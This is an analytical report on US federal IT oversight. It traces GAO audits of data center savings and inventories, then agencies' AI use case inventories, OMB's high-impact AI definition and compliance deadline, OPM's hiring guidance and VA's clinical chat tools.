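Agencies' estimates of their data center savings for 2016 to 2018 changed so much that no single year's estimate was a reliable guide. In November 2015 agencies told GAO that they planned to save about $4.0 billion over those three years. By April 2017 their published plans totaled $656 million, 84% less. GAO traced the drop to eight agencies that had published lower figures than they had given its auditors, and to a ninth that had not submitted a plan in time. Achieved and planned savings for the same years totaled $1.62 billion in August 2017 and $2.36 billion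 a year later, against an OMB goal of $2.7 billion.

Agencies thus saved 41% less than they had first promised in 2015 and 3.6 times as much as their 2017 plans implied. The low 2017 figure did not mean the program had collapsed, and a budget based on the 2015 figure would have overestimated the savings.

GAO also found that 11 agencies had given different figures for past savings in two separate reports, with a gap of about $1.5 billion between them. OMB ended the inconsistency in May 2020 by removing past savings from one of the reports, which also removed the comparison GAO had used to find the problem.

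### Who decides what counts as an idle server?

Underused servers were one of the main reasons for the program. In 2009 OMB reported that some federal servers were running at as little as 5% of capacity, far below its target of 60 to 70%. Yet a task force drew up 11 measures of data center performance in 2014, and none covered how busy the servers were. GAO recommended adding one, and OMB agreed but had not acted by March 2016.

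The 2016 policy did include a measure of server use, but in June 2019 OMB replaced it with a count of underused servers and let each agency define "underused." OMB also planned to set targets with each agency. In September 2022, 14 of the 17 agencies that still had data centers to improve reported meeting their target for server use. This is weak evidence of how busy the servers are, because an agency could meet the target by changing its definition.

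### What the program achieved

By August 2018, agencies had closed 6,250 of the 12,166 data centers they had ever listed, or just over half. Agriculture, Defense, Interior and Treasury accounted for 84% of the closures in the years for which GAO gave a breakdown. Many of the closed centers must have been small, but closing even a small one saves on power, cooling and maintenance.

In 2023 GAO reported total savings of $6.6 billion for fiscal years 2012 to 2021. This figure includes both cuts in actual spending and "cost avoidances", meaning spending that an agency expects not to need later. The agencies supplied the numbers, and GAO did not independently validate them. Even half the amount would exceed OMB's original $3 billion goal, although agencies took six years longer to get there. These figures support David Powner's remark that the government "saved billions" on data centers.

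The same report contains some of the best results in the series. In fiscal 2021, 23 of 24 agencies met their closure goals, closing 58 centers against a planned 43, but 12 of those agencies had planned no closures and made none. Twenty-two agencies met their savings goals, but eight of these had a goal of zero. Of the 17 agencies with applicable centers, eight met all four of OMB's performance targets in 2022, and another eight met three. In 2018, only two agencies had planned to meet every target that applied to them, though the targets were different then.

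The inventory itself is less encouraging. Subtracting the closures from the 2018 total leaves 5,916 open centers, the figure HSToday also gives. Three years later the inventory had 1,746. Closures explain only part of the drop. Even if agencies carried out all the closures they had planned, 1,009 by the end of September 2018 and 230 over the following two years, adding the 58 in fiscal 2021 makes 1,297 and leaves about 4,600 centers. So roughly 2,900 centers seem to have left the inventory without closing.

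OMB's June 2019 policy directed agencies to stop reporting spaces that were not designed as data centers. This was sensible for saving electricity, since the large centers offer the largest gains, but more doubtful for security, because an attacker can use a neglected server in a closet as well as one in a proper facility. GAO put the need to address "cybersecurity risks" in the title of its March 2020 review.

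### What made the lists better

By August 2015, five years after the first deadline, all 22 agencies whose inventories GAO had still found incomplete had substantially filled the gaps. That did not mean the lists contained every data center, and the reported total grew by nearly 1,600 between November 2015 and August 2018. An auditor working from documents will find blank fields far more easily than missing centers.

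One possible explanation for the improvement is that OMB asked for less. It dropped the software category in 2011, after 15 agencies had failed to complete it, and in 2013 it abolished the consolidation plans. GAO then considered only the inventories when it closed recommendations to complete both inventories and plans.

A second possible explanation is the December 2014 law that made GAO's reviews a yearly requirement and had OMB publish yearly savings goals. The law can't fully explain the improvement, because at least eight agencies had filled the gaps in their lists by July 2014. By then, GAO had already reported on the program three times at the request of members of Congress.

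Its effect is easier to see in what followed. The law brought back a version of the consolidation plan, and in 2017 only seven of the 23 plans submitted had all the required information. GAO kept asking, OMB met with agencies about their plans, and the last agency, OPM, finished its plan in January 2020. In March 2018, agencies and OMB had yet to complete 74 of the 81 recommendations GAO had made on data centers over the previous two years. By December 2022, they had carried out 110 of 126. Some of that progress came from easier targets, as the follow-up to the 2019 audit showed, but not all of it did.

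Closures also sped up. Agencies had closed 976 centers by May 2014, or around 240 a year. Over the next four and a quarter years they closed about 5,270, or more than 1,200 a year. The law probably helped, and so did the longer list, which now included thousands of small rooms that were easy to shut. Cloud services also gave agencies somewhere to move their systems. The audits don't contain enough information to separate these causes.

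Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that the mandate gave the chief information officer's office leverage to win support for the resources it needed. The six successful agencies in the 2019 audit credited, among other things, backing from senior leaders and an organization-wide communications plan. GAO did not ask the agencies that had done badly whether they had also used these practices, so the practices may be less decisive than they sound.

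The most likely explanation is that the same auditor came back almost every year with the same questions, and Congress read the answers. Signed assurances and one-off deadlines had produced little by themselves. The program's legal basis lapsed on October 1, 2022, which also ended the requirement for an annual review.

### Does the pattern hold for other lists?

Agencies also had trouble counting their software licenses, which may be easier to count than data centers because each license has a contract and an invoice, while the definition of a data center stretches from a computing hall to a closet. In 2014, GAO found that only two of the same 24 agencies had a comprehensive inventory of their licenses, 20 had a partial one, and two had none. As a result, GAO could not work out which applications the government used most, or to what extent agencies were buying too many or too few licenses.

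Congress passed a law on software license management in 2016. When GAO reviewed the subject again in January 2024, it could name the vendors whose licenses were most widely used, but not the most widely used products, because agencies' data were inconsistent and incomplete. A single license may bundle several products, and an agency may not track the use of each, so it may not know how much an AI tool added to an existing license is used. None of the nine agencies GAO examined closely had fully determined whether it was buying the right number of its most widely used licenses. Agencies had better license lists than in 2014, but they still did not know enough about how the licenses were used to act on those lists.

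The third list covers internet-connected devices, such as sensors, cameras and building controls. A 2020 law set security requirements for the devices agencies buy, and OMB later told agencies to inventory them by the end of September 2024. In December 2024, GAO reported that several agencies had not finished. This is weaker evidence than the other two cases because GAO was examining a first attempt around the time of the deadline. Still, the result is what one would expect from the data center record alone.

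## Are agencies' AI inventories any better?

The AI inventories began in December 2020, when President Trump ordered agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. Agencies count AI use cases, each of which is one reported application of AI to one agency task. The lists have grown much longer, and at least one appears more complete. But auditors have mostly checked the entries that agencies chose to include. In the few cases where someone could compare a public list with a second list, the public one was missing some uses.

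### The first lists

The Chief Information Officers Council, a committee of agencies' technology chiefs, issued the first reporting form in October 2021. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University published an early outside check, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, in 2023. They looked for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from the 2020 order, an earlier AI order and a 2020 law, and could confirm fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half the agencies they examined had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. They relied on public information, so they would have counted unannounced work as not done.

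In December 2023, GAO reported on the AI inventories of 23 agencies, the 24 largest except Defense. Twenty of them had sent OMB inventories for fiscal 2022, listing 1,241 uses of AI in all. NASA and Commerce accounted for more than half. Agencies had marked 888 of the uses as fit for public release. The Energy Department listed 117 uses and released none.

GAO judged five of the 20 inventories comprehensive, compared with one of 24 in the first round of data center inventories. The five came from the Departments of Justice and Education, the Social Security Administration, OPM and the National Science Foundation. Together they listed 19 uses, 1.5% of the total, and Education listed only one. Inventories this short are much easier to complete properly than NASA's, which had 390 uses.

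The other 15 inventories had one or more of these faults:

| Fault | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required item, such as the stage of development or a contact | 13 | 346 uses had no stage |
| Gave a stage that was not on the form | 9 | 151 uses; VA wrote "FDA approved" |
| Included research that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 uses |
| Included things that were not AI | 2 | State later removed 15 |
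| Listed the same use more than once | 4 | Eight uses had matching names and summaries |

Because many entries lacked a usable life-cycle stage, GAO could confirm only 228 of the 1,241 uses as operational. Officials blamed staff errors and differing readings of the instructions. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into use eventually.

Several of these faults made the lists too long. More than a fifth of the entries were research that did not belong there, much as the first data center list had included hundreds of rooms that did not qualify. GAO could find these errors by comparing each list with the form. It tested the data for obvious mistakes and read officials' written answers, but it did not search the agencies for AI that nobody had entered. A "comprehensive" inventory therefore fully described every use the agency reported, but could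 still omit others.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four recommendations, none of which concerned an inventory, according to GAO's record. Homeland Security and VA had offered their 2023 inventories as proof of improvement, but GAO found that both were still missing information. Transportation had followed the previous year's instructions, the same mistake three agencies made with the data center form in 2011.

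The agencies had some excuse, because the instructions kept changing. The council revised them in 2023 and again in August 2024, when it added new stages and 11 subject categories, and OMB issued another set for 2025.

### An agency that reported no AI

Three of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed reported no AI uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which in 2010 had sent a letter in place of a data center inventory, may have had nothing to report, but the Small Business Administration (SBA) had something to report.

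According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026), SBA adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials said they had believed the agency had no reportable AI from 2021 through 2023. They had not asked any office outside the chief information officer's.

In 2024 SBA introduced an agency-wide form and found 21 uses of AI, some in operation and some only planned. The agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

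SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 so that new leadership could review it. It published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after OMB's deadline. The inventory listed seven uses, all started between June and December 2025, and officials said that none was close to full implementation or had any end users yet. It therefore didn't cover the AI that SBA had used before the pause and had not reported for four years.

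GAO recommended that SBA write procedures for its AI inventory and make clear who is responsible for it, and SBA agreed. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require SBA to carry out the recommendation and submit a plan within 45 days of enactment.

SBA is one small agency, and staff turnover hit it hard. Still, the omission came to light more than two years after GAO's broader review recorded SBA as having no AI, in a study mostly about how AI might help small businesses win contracts. GAO has not published a comparable search of the other agencies' offices, so nobody knows how many similar omissions there are.

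### What counts as one use

SBA's main failure was not looking. An agency that does look has to decide what to count. For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to follow OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which amounts to five steps:

1. **Check whether the agency must report.** The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory. An agency that uses no AI emails OMB and posts a notice on its website.
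2. **Remove the exclusions.** Agencies leave out AI in national security systems and AI that they use to carry out basic or applied research. They must still list research AI if the aim is to develop an application for the agency's own use, if it already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations.
3. **Pick out high-impact AI.** Each of these uses gets its own entry, even if the product is an ordinary commercial one.
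4. **Group the common uses.** OMB names 20 everyday activities, and an agency may report each of them once, however many offices do it.
5. **List everything else singly.** This covers AI that the agency is planning, testing or using, and AI it has retired since the last inventory. It makes no difference whether the agency built or bought the AI, or whether the AI is part of some larger software package. Agencies in doubt should include the use.

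Agencies had to submit the results to OMB by December 22, 2025, and publish a version by January 28, 2026. They could withhold entries or details where the law allowed, such as under Freedom of Information Act exemptions. OMB did not allow them to withhold a use merely because the public does not interact with it, or to hide inefficiency or violations of the law, or to avoid embarrassment.

The 20 common activities include scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, summarizing reports, searching for agency information and unlocking a phone by face recognition. OMB says it groups them because listing every instance of off-the-shelf AI would be impracticable. That is hard to dispute, since readers would learn little from thousands of entries for software that edits prose.

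The list also includes more consequential uses, such as generating code and managing security controls for information systems. A tool that writes part of a payment system may appear in the same form as one that books a conference room, unless someone decides that the use is high-impact.

Congress required these inventories only through 2027. OMB's own requirement has no end date, but OMB can change that with a memo. The data center program lost its yearly audit when its legal basis lapsed in 2022.

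### One chat tool, one line or none

Suppose a department gives a chat tool to 40,000 employees, and they use it only to write first drafts. Drafting is on OMB's list of common activities, so the department certifies that it uses AI for first drafts, and the public inventory has one line for it. OMB's guidance does not require that line to name the product or give the number of users. If employees also start summarizing reports and writing code, the department adds two more lines, which would look the same if only 40 people were using the tool for those tasks.

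Some employees then begin using the tool to translate letters from the public. Translation is not among the 20 activities, so someone has to realize that this use should have its own entry and file one. A few benefits examiners also start relying on the tool to judge whether applicants qualify. This is very probably a high-impact use, which needs an entry with details about its safeguards. The person compiling the inventory will learn of it, and can add it to the public list, only if the examiners or their managers report it.

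Some tools don't appear in the inventory at all. The Pentagon is exempt from it, even though its project giving three million civilian and military staff access to AI models is probably the largest deployment of its kind in the government. The department keeps its own count, which officials put at 378 uses in February 2026, according to GAO.

A single product can also appear many times. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 entries that involve some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude. The number of use cases therefore depends heavily on how finely an agency divides up its work, and is a poor guide to how many people use AI or how much of their work they use it for.

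OMB collects 23 general items about each AI use, but the number of users is not one of them. Adding it would be a small change, and for chat tools it would probably be more informative than anything now on the form.

### How much of the growth is better reporting?

In July 2025 GAO reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which creates text, images and other content, had risen about ninefold, from 32 to 282. The government-wide total doubled from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, when 56 agencies submitted lists. The table compares these figures with the 2022 inventories. Its 2022 total for the 11 agencies is the sum of figures in GAO's earlier review.

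| Inventory year | The 11 agencies | Wider total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,103 | 1,241 at 20 large civilian agencies |
| 2023 | 571 | – |
| 2024 | 1,110 | 1,757 government-wide |
| 2025 | – | 3,611 government-wide |

The near-doubling from 2023 to 2024 only brought the count for these 11 agencies back to almost its 2022 level. Agencies very probably did not halve their use of AI in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, so they must have been cleaning up their lists or reading the rules differently. The research entries that GAO objected to can explain at most 277 of the 532 uses that disappeared, and GAO's reports do not explain the rest.

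The rise in generative AI is more convincing, because there was so little of it before. But GAO chose these agencies because they had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, so they are a poor sample of the government. Four of the 11 had reported none in 2023. Of the 282 uses in 2024, 159 were still ideas or in development, and the other 123 were in testing, in operation or already retired.

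How agencies classify research also affects the later totals. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that their counts fell in 2024 because the council had clarified what counted as research and development. In 2025 NASA listed 425 uses and Energy listed 340, or 765 together, and the government-wide total rose by 1,854. If both agencies had listed nothing in 2024, they would account for 41% of that increase. Their actual share must be smaller, because at least Energy listed some uses in 2024, but it could still be large.

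The Justice Department's 2022 inventory, one of that year's five "comprehensive" ones, listed four uses of AI. Its 2025 inventory listed 314. Some of the other 310 are surely new, but it is hard to believe that a department that includes the FBI had only four uses of AI in 2022.

Nobody has separated new AI uses from newly reported ones, and the published totals are not enough to do it. The number of AI projects has probably multiplied, though by less than the totals have. For everyday chat tools, the totals may understate the growth in use, because an agency can go from 100 users to 50,000 without adding an entry. The growth of the data center list was easier to interpret because most of the rooms on it already existed before they were listed.

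### When every field is complete

The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory has been examined repeatedly by GAO, the department's own inspector general and outside groups. In February 2024 GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses in the public inventory and learned from officials that one of them was not AI. The department acknowledged that it did not check whether listed uses were AI. By October 2024 it had written new guidance that makes a manager in each component responsible for the accuracy of its entries and has a department official review them. It carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations from that audit within a year. This was far quicker than the response to the government-wide review of 2023, perhaps because most of the eight concerned one system at one agency within the department.

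Leaving uses out of the public list was a more serious problem than mislabeling them. An inspector general's audit found that DHS documented 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The inspector general also found 66 uses that were on the department's internal inventory but missing from its public reporting, with no formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

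Three advocacy groups found something similar in records they obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to an article in Lawfare, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the department that arrests and deports people, was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 were in the public inventory. The gap of 19 may overstate the breach of the rules, because the law permits some withholding and a tool is not quite the same unit as a use case. SBA headquarters did not know what the agency had, whereas Homeland Security had an internal list but could not show why the 66 uses were missing from the public one.

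The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The next month, GAO found that it contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. This seems to be what GAO had recommended in December 2023, although GAO's public list still showed that recommendation as open in April 2026, with notes from 2024.

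Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) reached a much harsher verdict in October, in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*. They argue that DHS and ICE have not met "even the minimal transparency standards" of the Trump administration. According to EconoTimes, their concern is that the public cannot use the inventory to judge the risks and effects of particular systems, which is a separate question from whether its fields are complete.

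ICE's entry for an app called Mobile Fortify illustrates the difference. The app sends facial images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department. The department classes the app as high-impact and reports that it went into use in May 2025. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. It also states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" to monitor the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no monitoring results or error rate.

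OMB had not asked for either. For a high-impact use in full operation, agencies answer nine extra questions, seven of which are multiple choice, including the one on monitoring. OMB asks whether the agency tested the AI before deployment and asks it to describe any data it used to evaluate performance, but does not ask what the test found or how the AI performed. A department can therefore answer every question, and GAO can accurately confirm that it did, without telling a person the app misidentified how often that happens.

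The questions a department must answer also depend on whether it labels a use high-impact. ICE uses another tool, ELITE, to extract addresses from records such as warrants, which officers then review before deciding what to do. OMB presumes that this kind of use is high-impact, but the department determined that ELITE is not, so the nine questions do not apply to it. Each time a department removes the high-impact label from a use, it has fewer fields to fill in.

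## Do safeguards reach the AI tools that staff use?

OMB's seven minimum risk practices, such as testing before use and monitoring afterwards, are mandatory only for AI uses labeled high-impact. Other uses fall under ordinary privacy and security law and any generative AI policy the agency has written. By the April 2026 deadline, some agencies had carried out the practices, some had removed the high-impact label from uses that had it, and several had published nothing. The department with the most high-impact AI had never applied the label to the chat tools its clinicians were using.

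### What the label depends on

OMB's M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects. The sentence that introduces the 15 uses presumed to be high-impact repeats that phrase. The presumption therefore covers only AI that is already a principal basis, and an official who wants to overturn it has to answer the same question again. A footnote adds that AI can be part of the process in a high-impact category without meeting the definition.

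Elsewhere in the memo, OMB recognizes risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, and from AI whose influence the people involved do not notice. But the seven practices do not apply to such AI when it is not a principal basis for the decision.

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the phrase makes little technical sense, because AI in serious decisions usually informs a person. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, calls the current definition "extremely narrow". In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. But software that transcribes a benefits interview is part of the process, and so is a search box. A label that covered them all would bring back the problem Pahlka describes, in which staff spend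 their time on safeguards for things that hardly need them.

An agency that doesn't want to carry out the practices for a presumed use can decide that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision, run it as a limited pilot, waive a practice or stop using the AI. Agencies took each of these steps around the deadline.

### How many uses carry the label

Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact, or about 12%. Government Executive (2026) reported that number in April, and AI Analytics, which rebuilt OMB's published file in August, got the same number in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Another 110 entries are labeled separately as uses that an agency presumed high-impact and then judged not to be. AI Analytics warns that searching the file for "high-impact" will count those 110 by mistake.

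VA reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 48%, so FedScoop's statement that most of them are at VA is slightly too strong. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, VA classed its other 152 uses as not high-impact and put none in the "presumed but not" category. By contrast, FedScoop counted 51 high-impact uses among Homeland Security's active ones in January 2026, and 46 that the department had presumed high-impact and then judged not to be. If OMB's file has the same figures, Homeland Security accounts for about 42% of the government's 110 uses in that category.

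Some of the contrast between VA and Homeland Security must be real, since software that reads medical scans affects decisions more directly than software that pulls addresses out of warrants. But Homeland Security said of most of its 46 that the AI only supports a decision somebody else makes. VA labeled much of its medical AI even though it also supports a clinician's decision.

The labeled share of the inventory was higher in 2024, at roughly 16%, under the two older labels. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, because it began to include research. Only one of the 425 was high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 share is about 14%. The rest of the fall may come from the narrower test or from growth in routine uses, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

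### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had known about most of the practices since March 2024. OMB extended the earlier memo's December 2024 deadline by a year for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). The old labels covered about 300 uses, so probably more than half got extensions. Just Security (2025) noted that the earlier memo was still in force after President Trump took office. M-25-21 then moved the deadline to comply or stop to April 3, 2026.

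Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the article gives results for 15 of them.

| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied; lists one high-impact use, which removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them to an earlier stage |
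| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Took the label off a records management system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Took the label off both of its deployed high-impact uses |
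| General Services Administration | Said it had ended no use for noncompliance; its inventory gives no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not respond and had posted no update |

Only Labor and VA both said they had complied and published entries that supported the claim. We cannot calculate a compliance rate for all 28 agencies from the list, and an agency with no public evidence of meeting the deadline may still have met it. Still, the five agencies with no public evidence of compliance included Health and Human Services, which reported more uses than any other agency, and the two departments whose AI most directly affects people's liberty.

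Removing the high-impact label can be the right decision. Energy's two uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant in a laboratory is not obviously a principal basis for decisions. Energy also recorded a waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it had classed as not high-impact. Such tools need no waiver, so someone there seems to have misread the rules, though on the cautious side.

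Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. It had been through a partial government shutdown, which Darrell West of Brookings did not accept as an excuse, because people knew the deadline was coming. The department had by then filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found these changes:

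- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.
- ICE moved a license plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot", a stage that can be exempt from the practices. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE gave June 2025 as the start date for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. In January it had listed the tool as not yet deployed.
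- ICE retired two high-impact tools. One, called Hurricane Score, had rated the likelihood that people awaiting immigration proceedings would abscond, and ICE had used it since 2019.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

Retiring Hurricane Score may be the deadline's most significant result at the department, if the deadline was the reason. Outside experts could not point to any reason ICE gave, and Wirtschafter could only guess that the tool had not helped as intended. The license plate reader is harder to defend. It had operated for ten months, a long time for what the department then called a pilot, and OMB wants the practices applied to pilots too where practicable.

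The facial recognition app Mobile Fortify is an example of how "comply or stop" worked for a tool that an agency wanted to keep. In January, eight months after agents began using the app, ICE had not finished its impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or established an appeal process. Agents were still using the app after the April deadline, and the updated public entry did not appear until July.

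### Missing safeguards or missing records?

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some safeguard information, which could mean that agencies skipped the safeguards or only failed to document them. Evidence from two law enforcement and tax agencies suggests that both happened.

FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported before the deadline that the FBI had 50 uses of AI, up from 19 a year earlier. Nine were high-impact, including facial recognition, matching biometric data across large collections and identifying vehicles. The FBI had not completed the required impact assessments. Other parts of the Justice Department had not either, but said the work was in progress. An impact assessment is one of the seven practices, so a use without one lacks a safeguard as well as a record. Justice had posted no update when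 FedScoop checked in April, so outsiders could not tell whether the FBI had finished.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had both problems. In September 2026 its independent auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reported on how the agency checks the data behind its high-impact models. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that IRS managers and data scientists said in interviews that they did check data quality. But only one of the five cases that auditors examined had documents showing how staff had tested the data. Managers admitted that they had not made written procedures a priority.

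Five cases is a small number, and a competent data scientist can check a dataset well without writing anything down. Without a record, though, no one can repeat the check when the data changes, and an auditor has to rely on what the people who did it say. The inspector general warned of inaccurate or biased results and large financial losses, but the article reports no case of either. The IRS agreed to standardize its checks and says it has done so.

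The auditors also found problems with the practices themselves. The IRS promised that impact assessments for the high-impact AI it had already deployed would be complete "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline. Under OMB's rule, the agency should have stopped using any of that AI in April unless a waiver or exemption applied.

### The hiring memo

OPM's August 2026 advice shows how much can turn on "principal basis". Kupor's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo from OPM's director, lists four uses of AI that are generally not high-impact:

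1. Drafting job descriptions, announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions.
2. Supporting officials who evaluate applicants, which includes screening résumés and summarizing candidates.
3. Checking a hiring file for missing documents before the final offer.
4. Analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

Most of the dispute is about the second. Kupor accepts that human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category. But he argues that when an official reads the applicant's own documents, judges them against the criteria and records the reasons, that review supplies the justification for the decision, and the AI's summary only helps the official find the evidence. He applies this argument even to AI that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

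The memo's conditions are stricter than its headline conclusion suggests. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if the file has their signatures. The same applies if the written reasons for a rejection merely repeat the AI's. Agencies must document each decision not to label a use high-impact, and OPM's model wording commits them to revisit that decision if audits show that human review is not working. The memo gives OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

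An agency has to classify a tool that summarizes job applications before it knows whether busy recruiters will read the applications or only the summaries. Finding out takes monitoring, which OMB requires only for high-impact AI. Kupor partly makes up for this by asking for sampling and quality checks, especially when the output would remove someone from consideration.

His conditions also limit how much time the AI can save. OPM complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a goal of 80. An official who rereads the whole application saves less time than one who trusts the summary, so the offices under the most pressure to speed up will be the most tempted to skip the rereading that keeps the label off.

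OPM has a point that agencies can be too cautious. Its chief information officer said they were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, which the definition does not support. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Alder that the clear instructions were generally a positive step, but he worried that a tool could summarize candidates and recommend some of them without any of the minimum practices. He also pointed out that the high-impact label does not forbid anything, a point also made in the memo.

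ICE had already tried such a tool. In January 2026 it began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, while testing, the impact assessment and the independent review were still in progress. Homeland Security classed the tool as high-impact, and ICE had retired it by July. Under the August memo, another agency could run a similar tool without the high-impact label if its officials met Kupor's conditions.

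### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Two general-purpose chat tools at VA fell outside the category, although the department seems to comply very well on these measures. It labeled more uses than any other agency, did not argue that any of them should be excluded, and filled in its forms. However, Friedler found its 2025 entries less informative about safeguards than those from 2024.

An OMB official said in April that more than three quarters of the 24 largest agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The most thorough audit of what staff do with these chatbots is the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published on June 11, 2026.

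VA lets staff enter patient information into two AI tools: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in a transcript or part of a patient's record, adds a prompt (an instruction to the AI), and gets back a draft note or summary, which the clinician can then copy into the patient's health record. Neither tool could search the web during the review, so they relied on out-of-date information. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

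VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, so the auditors looked for indirect signs. A discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, and a second AI site had 4,835. Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, and 79 of the 135 prompts in it were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries.

The 79 prompts show that clinical use was happening, and it was not hidden, since the app was on a site that the chief AI officer's team hosted. They do not show that 59% of chat tool use at VA is clinical, because people who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic than most, and each prompt may serve one clinician or many.

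VA did not test or select the prompts. It offered staff training, presentations and non-binding tips. To show why prompt wording matters, VA OIG cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documents. The AI made things up at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. It left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. The rates of serious errors were therefore roughly 0.7% for inventions and 0.6% for omissions. The study didn't test VA's tools, and VA had no comparable figures for them.

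#### The same task with and without the label

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. The department classed it as high-impact.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Drafts a note from the conversation | Draft notes, summaries and other text from what staff paste in |
| Availability | Pilot | VA staff generally |
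| High-impact label | Yes | No |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring under M-25-21 | Yes | No |

VA applied the full set of practices to the scribe, although it might have been able to use the exemption for pilots. The tools already open to staff across the department had none of them.

VA's AI leaders reasoned that the chat tools were like a search engine and that users were responsible for what they did with the results. They also said rapid access was a higher priority than safeguards they thought impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

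VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text, such as a note about a patient's visit. It agreed that the leaders' wish to cut bureaucracy was consistent with M-25-21, but noted that the memo also requires safeguards proportionate to the expected risks. The memo is also more specific than the leaders' summary about who should assess and accept risk. OMB wants "trained and accountable agency officials" at the lowest appropriate level to do so, and a nurse does not fit that description just by having a login.

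VA leaders decided to put speed first, and clinicians used tools that the department had given them for work involving patient information. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) wrongly attributes the rush to the clinicians.

After the inspector general issued a preliminary warning in January, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. This is again the argument that AI is not the principal basis for those decisions, and it has some merit because a draft note is not a diagnosis. But it also applies to the scribe, whose drafts clinicians can correct too, and VA labeled the scribe high-impact. VA would need to explain why the same task is high-impact in one product and not in the other.

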